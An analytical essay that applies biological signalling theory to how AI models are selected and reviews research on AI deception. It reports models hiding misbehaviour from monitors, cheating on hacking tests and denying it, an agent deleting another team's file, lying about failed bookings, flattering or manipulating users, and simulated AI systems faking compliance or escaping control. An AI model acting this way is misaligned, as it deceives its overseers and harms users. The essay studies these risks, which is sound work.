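In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022) looked for this effect in turtle-headed sea snakes, an almost non-venomous species, in two bays in New Caledonia. About 80% of these snakes are black, around 10% have black-and-white bands like those of venomous species in the same bays, and the rest have grey bands that darken with age. The researchers made 2,673 captures over 18 years. Fewer new snakes of a colour joined the population after years when that colour was unusually common, and more joined after years when it was rare.

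Mimicry would explain this, and small fish flee from banded snakes and attack black ones. But random errors in the yearly counts would produce part of this pattern, because a lower count usually follows one that is too high by chance. Survival among the marked snakes also didn't differ between colours, so any protection must mainly benefit the very young.

The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* notes that predators impose this kind of selection by learning to avoid the dangerous species' appearance. Users who never find out that an answer was wrong can't learn this way, so imitations can become common without losing their effect.

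### Do honest signals have to be costly?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they burden the signaler. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because only a strong male can bear it. Alan Grafen later published a mathematical model that seemed to prove Zahavi right, and concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

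Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reject this conclusion. Consider a chick begging for food. Let z be the amount it asks for and ẑ the amount that is best for the parent to give. The chick's benefit B(z) is still rising at ẑ, so it is tempted to exaggerate. Begging also has other effects on the chick's fitness, which the researchers call the trade-off T. Honest begging is stable if T has this form near ẑ:

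T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)²

B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and ε is any positive number. Adding B and T gives the chick's total fitness near ẑ:

w(z) = B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

The chick's fitness is highest at ẑ, so it does best by asking for exactly that amount. D is the change in fitness from sending an honest signal. D is the same for every request, so it does not affect which request is best. Sending an honest signal can therefore in itself lower the chick's fitness, leave it unchanged or even raise it.

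A warranty works in a similar way. Suppose two developers can promise to pay customers $1,000 for every wrong answer. One is wrong once in 1,000 answers, so the promise would cost it an average of $1 per answer. The other is wrong once in 20, so it would pay an average of $50. If the promise brings in an extra $20 per answer, only the accurate developer will make it. Now suppose a trade association gives $5 per answer to anyone who makes the promise. The accurate developer gains $4 per answer even before customers respond, while the inaccurate one would still lose $25. The promise remains a reliable sign of accuracy even though it no longer costs the accurate developer anything.

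*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) is closer to this position than Grafen's earlier claim suggests. The model starts with a trait that already varies with quality, such as the tail length that is best for flight. Good males barely need to exaggerate if their ideal tails are much longer than those of poor males, because a poor male would fly badly with a long tail. If the ideal length hardly varies, faking is easy and good males have to grow tails far longer than is useful. Halving the rate at which ideal length increases with quality doubles the exaggeration that the best males approach.

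Both groups agree that the potential loss from faking keeps signals honest, however much or little honest senders lose. They disagree over whether to keep the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019) call it erroneous in *The Handicap Principle* and trace how it became accepted anyway. Számadó and colleagues point out that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the train is a handicap. They also acknowledge that their own model describes honest outcomes but can't show that evolution will reach one.

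A language model can produce a confident tone, neat headings and a long explanation about as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. By this theory, these features can't be reliable signs of accuracy, and making them harder for everyone to produce wouldn't help. A machine-checkable proof is different because false statements have no valid proofs.

### Shared interests

Signals can also stay informative when sender and receiver want similar things. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) measured how much agreement this takes. In its games, the world is in one of three equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends one of three signals, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of three actions. Sending a signal doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games with random payoffs for each level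 of agreement between the two players' rankings of the actions, then searched for equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The more the players agreed, the more games had an equilibrium in which the receiver used information from the signals. A few games had such an equilibrium even when the players ranked the actions in opposite orders. In one of these, a compromise action gives each player 5 in a certain state, though each would get 6 from its own favourite action. The receiver doesn't switch to its favourite because the sender sometimes sends the same signal in another state, where that action would give the receiver nothing. The receiver's actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the world, out of a possible 1.58.

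These results show when informative signals are possible, but not how often they arise. Every game in the main sample also had an equilibrium without useful information. For an AI developer, agreement with users depends largely on pass-through and on whether users notice wrong answers.

### Punishment can be too weak or too strong

Receivers can make faking less worthwhile by punishing it. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment on cooperative fish with a facial stripe that varies in darkness. Fish whose stripes the researchers had darkened received 2.6 times as much aggression as untreated controls, and fish whose stripes they had lightened received 1.5 times as much. The other fish therefore punished misleading stripes whether they were too dark or too pale.

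The agents in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, a simulation study, have no memory and no preference for being truthful themselves. They punish agents that have deceived them, which is enough to make signals reliable if the punishment is harsh, but deception persists if it is mild.

Harsh punishment can backfire when evaluators make mistakes. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao suppose that humans restrict the replication of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. Four types compete:

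- Self-directed systems usually incur the penalty but sometimes escape it by mistake.
- Compliant systems really help, which takes resources, and humans occasionally penalise them by mistake.
- Display systems spend resources on looking compliant and always fool the evaluators.
- Escape systems spend resources on replicating where humans have no control.

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance lowers a system's growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Real compliance spreads only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's offspring. Self-directed systems grow faster than compliant ones if the penalty is smaller, and if it is larger, mistaken penalties harm compliant systems so much that display systems outgrow them.

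When evaluators judge more accurately, real compliance wins over a wider range of penalties. If they misjudged only one system in twenty, it would win at any penalty above about 11%. But the example assumes that faking takes more resources than helping. If faking lowered growth by 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would favour real compliance. Imitating useful information often takes less work than producing it, as when a system gives a plausible tax answer instead of a correct one. Stronger penalties then can't help unless evaluators also get better at detecting imitations.

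Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

### Alignment tests as selection

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens when developers use test scores to decide which models to build on. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has an alignment signal, which determines how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which measures the good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies, and true value has no direct effect on selection. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

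If ρ is the correlation between how good beliefs look and how much good they do, the deceptive share before selection is:

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The calculated share of deceptive beliefs, those that look good but are harmful, is 25% when how good a belief looks is unrelated to how good it is, and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. In the simplest simulations, selection at zero correlation raised this share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, including harmful ones.

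The average test score at the end was between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, while true value ranged from about zero to 0.40, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told a perfect test from a useless one.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. A tenth of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, but deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the increase, because beliefs from the neutral group also count as deceptive if they look slightly good and do slight harm.

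Eicher then tested several remedies. Evaluators who got better at recognising true value reduced deception but also lowered the models' test scores, which he considers economically destructive. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done alone. Combining both remedies with mutation, which gives models random new beliefs, cut the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points and raised true value without lowering scores. He didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

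### Programs that design their successors

Future AI systems could design their own successors, so their variation may not be random. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models this process as movement through an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. Humans can't control what a program proposes, but they decide its fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive.

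Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because each program could design a successor worse than itself until fitness falls to zero. Harris therefore adds a condition called locking, under which every program has at least a small probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes further copies of itself.

With locking, average fitness approaches the highest value that any program can reach, as long as that value is finite. Call it f*, and choose any level a slightly below it. The argument then has three steps:

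1. Locked programs with fitness above a multiply by more than a in every generation, and so do all their descendants.
2. Everything else multiplies by at most a. This is obvious for programs with fitness of a or less. An unlocked program with higher fitness loses at least a share η of its offspring to locked lines, so the rest multiply by at most (1 − η)f*, which is less than a if a is close enough to f*.
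3. The locked programs with fitness above a therefore take over. Since a can be as close to f* as we like, average fitness approaches f*.

Now suppose humans can't distinguish real capability from successful deception, and both add to fitness:

f = f_C + f_D

Harris assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other. The highest possible fitness is then the maximum of f_C plus the maximum of f_D. Average fitness approaches this total, and neither part can exceed its own maximum, so both must approach their maximums. Selection therefore produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

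For example, capability might add up to 1.5 to a program's growth factor per generation, and deception up to 0.5. A locked program with the maximum of both then doubles every generation, while an equally capable honest one multiplies by 1.5. If the two types start in equal numbers, the deceptive type outnumbers the honest one by about 315 to 1 after 20 generations.

### How much depends on the assumptions

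The program with the most capability and the most deception has the highest fitness whether the two effects add or multiply, as long as more deception increases fitness at every level of capability. That condition fails if scores have a ceiling that a capable program can reach honestly, because deception then doesn't increase its fitness.

Independence matters more, because capability and deception may compete for the same resources. Suppose a developer has 100 hours to improve a product. Each hour spent on accuracy adds 2 points to its score, and each hour spent on presentation adds 3. The product scores highest if the developer spends every hour on presentation, so selection for the score would lead the developer to neglect accuracy instead of maximising it.

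If an answer's score were the hours spent on accuracy times the hours spent on presentation, splitting a fixed number of hours equally would give the highest score. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) finds a similar tendency in animals. Survival and mating success multiply, so selection favours roughly balanced investment in both, and larger signals tend to come from better males. An evaluator could try to imitate this by giving no credit for presentation unless the answer also passes an accuracy check.

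A program that understands people well can probably both inform and mislead them better, so selecting for capability alone could also increase the ability to deceive.

Locking is technically easy, because software can copy itself exactly. The assumption that a locked program's fitness would stay constant is less plausible. Humans in the model reward a trick equally whether one program uses it or all of them do, but real evaluators might discover a common trick and stop rewarding it. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out how AI systems and humans respond to each other. If evaluators learn, deception can persist only if programs keep finding new tricks.

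Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. Programs might still game the task, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators. Whether this is an improvement depends on how easily programs can fool human judges and how easily they can game objective tests.

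### Human judges

Raters can prefer an answer for its style even when it doesn't flatter anyone. Suppose they compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious correct one. They notice the error 30% of the time and choose the correct answer. Otherwise, they choose the confident answer 75% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 52.5% of comparisons, so training on these ratings would favour it. Raters would have to notice more than a third of the errors to reverse this.

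Studies of now-obsolete models found such biases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an assertive tone distorted raters' judgement of how many factual errors an answer contained. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval. The models didn't get better at the tasks, but people with limited time accepted more of their wrong answers.

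Public leaderboards have had a similar problem. Chatbot Arena ranked models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. When its organisers corrected the ranking for length and formatting in 2024, several models changed places. These older results are good evidence that the bias can occur, but they don't show how large it is with current models and raters.

### Tests that reward guessing

A confident tone can't affect a score based on an answer key, but the scoring rule may still reward a model for pretending to know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40. The other guesses and gets 8 of them right. If only correct answers count, the guesser wins by 68 to 60, although it has given its users 32 false answers. If the rule also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would lose by 36 to 60. More generally,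 if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k).

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, says that every major evaluation dataset encourages false answers in this way. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong guesses. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly.

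Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October 2026, the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which means Astra guessed about 15 times as often as Argon when each lacked the answer.

A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 67% of its answers correct. A buyer needs to know both figures and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

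Developers' own figures can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it lowered the hallucination rate stated in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for the previous model from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Buyers had to take either version on trust because both came from the seller.

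### Tests that models can cheat

Models can also pass an objective test without doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the file that contained the answer. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when counting honest solutions alone.

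Explicit bans and warnings reduced cheating considerably. But eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. As in Lo and Zhao's model, pressure against one kind of misbehaviour made another relatively more attractive.

Selecting models for honest solutions instead of passes would remove much of the reward for cheating. But somebody would then have to inspect how each model reached its answer, and models could try to deceive the inspector. Even when scoring is objective, models still have a motive to deceive people if those people also punish cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

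Cheating rates vary even more than guessing rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

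| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates suggest that training on objective tasks doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, but they don't prove the models would behave as well in situations unlike the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to get a good score without good behaviour.

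The habit may also affect behaviour outside the tests. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests but the highest guessing rate of the four that Artificial Analysis reported in October and November. A company that chose models only by cheating rate would therefore pick one that, when it doesn't know a fact, gives a wrong answer more often than it admits not knowing.

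## When approval and continued use reward flattery and manipulation

An assistant can become popular by making people feel good or making conversations hard to end, even if it doesn't seem accurate. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers rarely set out to produce it, but they keep the versions that score well on some measure of success, and their choice of measure can determine whether sycophancy spreads.

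### Approval, time and benefit

A developer can choose between versions of an assistant by comparing users' immediate approval, the time they spend with it, or the benefits they would endorse later. Suppose users ask two versions, Assistants A and B, about a quarrel with a sister. Assistant A asks how the sister sees the quarrel and suggests an apology. Assistant B tells users they did nothing wrong. Each starts with half the users, and the developer then divides the users in proportion to the assistants' scores on the chosen measure.

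| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | B's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Minutes per conversation | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Users glad of the advice three months later | 70% | 40% | 36% |

Users approve of B more, but they spend longer with A because they argue with it, and they benefit more from A later. Now suppose B starts answering every goodbye with a teasing question, which adds 15 minutes to its average conversation. B then leads on both approval and time, averaging 35 minutes to A's 30, although its advice is no better.

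The three measures often agree. If a recipe fails, the cook gives it a thumbs-down and doesn't come back for another. The measures diverge mainly when good advice is unwelcome or its benefits take a long time to appear.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

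The usual tests before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The update had reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

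Users' ratings favoured the update twice, first in training and then in the trial, before OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The flattery was also blatant enough for users to complain in public. A version that flattered only slightly more than its predecessor might have stayed in use.

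### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of ratings more directly by training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated therapy clients wanted support for habits such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage those habits. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

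Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of clients rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these clients from their background descriptions and treated nearly everyone else properly.

An example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while vulnerable users approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that gives everyone good advice earns 79% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns about 12%. A model that gives each group what it prefers earns 80.2%. A developer who saw only the average would see a 1.2-percentage-point improvement over giving everyone good advice. The model doesn't have to identify vulnerable users reliably, because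 targeting raises approval as long as more than 54% of the people it singles out are vulnerable.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding general safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When a second model was used to filter out harmful conversations, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

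The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and trained models that are now obsolete. The experiment therefore shows what flawed ratings can select for, but it doesn't measure how often real users give such ratings.

### Competing for an audience

Approval can also be a purchase, a vote or a click. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people compared two messages about the same item, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

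| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

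In five of the six cases, false or misleading messages became more common, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Llama's social media posts were the exception and became both more popular and more accurate.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and the paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from training Llama on winning messages alone, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from training Llama on the audience's thoughts as well. The summary's election figures combine results from two models.

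Training may also have increased false claims for reasons unrelated to the audience. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but Qwen's success rate barely changed, at 50.1%. If audiences had been rewarding the misleading claims, Qwen should have won more often.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they judged only the text and never received a product. A customer who expects silicone and gets hard plastic can return the case and leave a bad review. Someone who reads an inflated death toll in a post may never learn that it is wrong, so competition for attention probably rewards false claims more than competition for sales does.

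### Why people return to an assistant that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often AI models agree with users who seek personal advice. They first tested 11 models, most of which have since been replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

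The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Results were similar in two experiments where another 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

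These experiments had no neutral version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint with the same title that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable. People may therefore have preferred the first version partly because they disliked being condemned.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version that presented several perspectives. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so this is not a fully independent replication. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by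 chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that they felt understood and the conversation was easy, whereas those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity.

People therefore still prefer the sycophantic AI when the alternative is neutral, but the harm to their judgement is less certain. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because people can become surer that they were right without blaming anyone else more. But it suggests that some of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the critical AI making people doubt themselves.

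### When users try to say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners and earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so longer conversations can bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when users try to leave. GPT-4o posed as a user of six apps, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app.

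Five of the apps answered 37.4% of goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a mental health app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The difference is only weak evidence that a company's aims affect how its chatbots behave, because it rests on one such app. The audit can't show whether the other companies trained their chatbots to manipulate users or the chatbots learned to do it from human conversations.

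The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read an exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
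|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back physically | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it more. The hint made people curious, and some of the other replies provoked them into answering back. In about three quarters of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

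Selection on time spent can favour different tactics depending on how long the developer measures it. Suppose 5% of users normally quit each month. Holding users back makes a 15-minute conversation about 5% longer, so it reduces total use if it raises monthly quitting above about 5.3%. If quitting rose to 8%, users would spend about a third less time with the app. In that case, a developer who measured only single conversations would keep the reply that holds users back, but one who followed users for a year would drop it. The hint lengthens conversations by 9% with no measured increase in the intention to leave, so both developers could keep it.

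That last result should be read with some caution. The neutral reply in the later experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have annoyed people and made the hint look harmless by comparison. Participants also rated an imaginary app rather than deciding whether to leave a real one. People said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations with three other chatbots, although the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

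### Users who notice flattery

Many people recognise and dislike sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot with business ideas they knew to be bad, or pretended to be a different person. Others put the same question to rival chatbots or noticed that the answer changed with the wording. Many found the praise irritating and lost trust in the answers, and some wrote instructions to suppress it.

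Others wanted affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing it entirely. Comfort that serves the user's own aims isn't sycophancy, but a chatbot comforting someone after a loss may use much the same words as one excusing bad behaviour.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the sample can't show how many users notice it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants in their experiments often described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair, and they found no detectable difference in how often users of the two versions mentioned objectivity. This suggests many people don't notice sycophancy unless they look for it.

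A flattering assistant can retain more users than a candid one, even if many of those who notice the flattery leave. Suppose 80% of a candid assistant's users return each month, while a flattering assistant keeps 88% of the users who enjoy it and 40% of those who see through it. If a fifth of users see through it, the flattering assistant has 78.4% of its original users after one month, compared with 80% for the candid one. After two months it leads by 65.2% to 64%, because most of the users who saw through it have left. If half of users see through it, it takes the lead after eight months. Users who see through the flattery can change this result if they warn people who haven't yet started using the assistant.

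### Lawsuits and reputation

Lawsuits can make manipulation expensive even if most users stay. In the last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people rated how much a company deserved to be sued. The average rating was 37 out of 100 when its chatbot pretended to hold the user back, and 17 when it gave either the neutral reply or the hint. The threat of legal action may therefore discourage only the cruder tactics.

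Damage to a company's reputation followed the same pattern. When the chatbot pretended to hold the user back, people's intention to criticise the app or warn others about it nearly doubled, from 35 to 67 out of 100, while the hint left it at 36. After the experiment with live chats, one participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on Reddit, where others called such replies clingy or possessive.

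De Freitas and colleagues also mention legal disputes involving Character.AI and Chai. Of the five apps in the audit that manipulated departing users, these two did so least often, at 26.5% and 13.5% of goodbyes. Legal disputes therefore don't necessarily involve the companies whose chatbots manipulate these users most often.

### Measuring benefit later

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In the two-assistant example, a developer who combined thumbs-up ratings with the three-month follow-up would prefer A if the follow-up counted for more than 40% of the score. But a delayed measure helps only if it reflects how much users benefit, and satisfaction and continued use may not.

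Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal topics with their assigned version of the AI every other day. Users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and they felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. A developer who relied on ratings after three weeks instead of instant ratings would still have chosen the sycophantic version. Retention could also mislead the developer, because users who recognize the flattery may have left before it is measured.

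The ranking changed when the researchers asked users about their lives instead of the AI. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory. But a company would need only about 400 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to measuring it for a service with millions of users.

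Some benefits don't depend on users' opinions. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports step counts as well as user ratings from a six-week trial of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. The empathetic version tended to increase step counts more, and participants trusted it more. Warmth can therefore accompany real benefit, and a developer who measures outcomes doesn't have to penalise it. But 18 participants didn't complete the six weeks, and dropouts can distort the results if people the chatbot didn't help are more likely to leave.

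Measuring outcomes also helps because an assistant can influence what users later endorse. If it persuades a user that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, the user may still be grateful for the advice a year later. A developer could check whether the two are speaking again, which is harder to distort, but that would be the wrong measure for a user who had good reason to break off contact. For personal advice, a developer would probably need several measures and some knowledge of what each user wanted.

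None of these experiments trained a model on delayed benefit, so it is unknown how much sycophancy that would remove. Training on later outcomes might even teach models subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to test this properly.

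It may be safer to keep delayed measures out of training and use them only to decide which versions to release, since a model can't learn to exploit a score it never trains on. But developers would have to wait for the results. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, roughly one every ten weeks, so the results of a three-month follow-up would often arrive after the next version had replaced the one being measured.

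## When systems persist because leaving is costly

People may keep using an assistant after noticing its flattery or mistakes because switching to another would take too much time or money, or be too painful. Continued use that depends on the difficulty of leaving rather than on current merit is called lock-in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) traces it to two causes. Switching costs arise when customers want their own purchases to work together over time, as when an accounting firm needs this year's software to open last year's files. Network effects arise when customers want to be compatible with other people.

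| Source of lock-in | What a user would lose by leaving an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Stored memory and data | Past chats and the assistant's notes on the user's work |
| Integration | Connections to email, files and other software |
| Habit | Familiar menus, and prompts that the user knows will work |
| Network effects | Templates and add-ons shared with colleagues |
| Attachment | A character that the user has come to like |

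### A $300 move

Suppose a rival assistant's better answers would be worth an extra $20 a month to a user, but switching would cost $300 in retyping and lost time. The user would break even after 15 months. Someone who looks 12 months ahead expects to gain $240 from the better answers and stays, while someone who looks 16 months ahead expects $320 and leaves.

If every user looks 12 months ahead, the present assistant can be worth up to $25 a month less to them than a rival without losing any of them. Within that range, usefulness has no covariance with growth among existing customers, so selection can't act on it.

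Staying is sometimes the right choice. AI improves quickly, and if the current assistant will match the rival within a year, moving would lose the user $60. But a user who expects this every year and is always wrong will have given up $1,200 after five years to avoid paying $300.

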